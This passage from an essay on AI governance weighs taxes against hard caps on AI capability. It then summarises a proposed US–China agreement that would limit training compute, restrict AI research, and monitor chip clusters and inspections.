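A tax suits harms that grow steadily with AI's capabilities, such as disruption that society needs time to adapt to, but it works poorly as a halt because a company that expects to earn enough can pay it and carry on. If the danger appears suddenly at some level, a slightly higher tax just before that level gives little protection. The essay therefore sets a hard cap above the tax to deal with misalignment and catastrophic misuse, and a separate cap on the computing power used for any single training run.

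The hard cap brings back developers' incentive to bunch just below it, but duties that rise as developers approach the limit can weaken that incentive. In the earlier calculation of a developer's safety margin, a tax that took half the gain from each extra point would widen the best margin from 10.2 points to 11.8 and cut the chance of crossing by accident from 2.1% to 0.9%.

The essay also argues for adjustable rules over a complete pause, because nobody knows in advance when slowing down will matter most. A cap could rise each year at a rate that regulators change as they learn more. But companies could lobby over that rate, as opponents of California's AI law did over its revenue threshold.

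### A prohibition from the start

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a default prohibition, led by the United States and China, on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

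These limits are also thresholds, and a developer would have good reason to plan a run of 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the upper one. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they chose training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Their upper limit is less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 and about 1/460 of the estimated compute for Grok-3. A model trained at the limit with 2025 methods should therefore be well short of dangerous.

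The draft also addresses some ways around the limits. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. With 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, had fast connections or worked together, and governments could not split groups up to escape the rule. Developers couldn't lower their FLOP count by using shorter numbers, because each operation would still count as at least one.

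A compute limit does not account for the quality of the training method, so the proposal restricts research as well. Otherwise better methods would allow more capable models under the limit each year, as they do under Europe's fixed threshold. A single invention can also bring years' worth of improvement at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about seven.

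A ban on research is harder to check than a limit on chips, because research can produce new ideas without a large building or power supply. Inspectors would rely on intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the necessary skills. Medium-sized training runs would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in one of them would be evidence of forbidden research.

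The thresholds would be hard to loosen by lobbying because either the United States or China could veto a change. The head of the agreement's technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

Monitoring would be a large undertaking. Within 120 days, governments would have to find every group of chips above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. They would also have to update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. If inspectors could not verify how the chips were being used, the operators would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, but sites with fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find.

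People would also lose the benefits of better AI, possibly for decades. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason, and says he joined the field because he expected AI to speed up medical research. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and existing models would remain available. But developers might never build a general model that could have helped with many diseases.

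Keeping the chips for these uses also shortens the breakout time. A country that abandoned the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly, but could need a decade or more if the chips and the factories that make them were gone. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to preserve the value of current AI.

They wrote in 2025 that their plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that further progress would weaken it. Once a model that can cause a catastrophe exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as limit training, and that would take more invasive inspections. Since Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, an agreement signed now might need those controls from the start.
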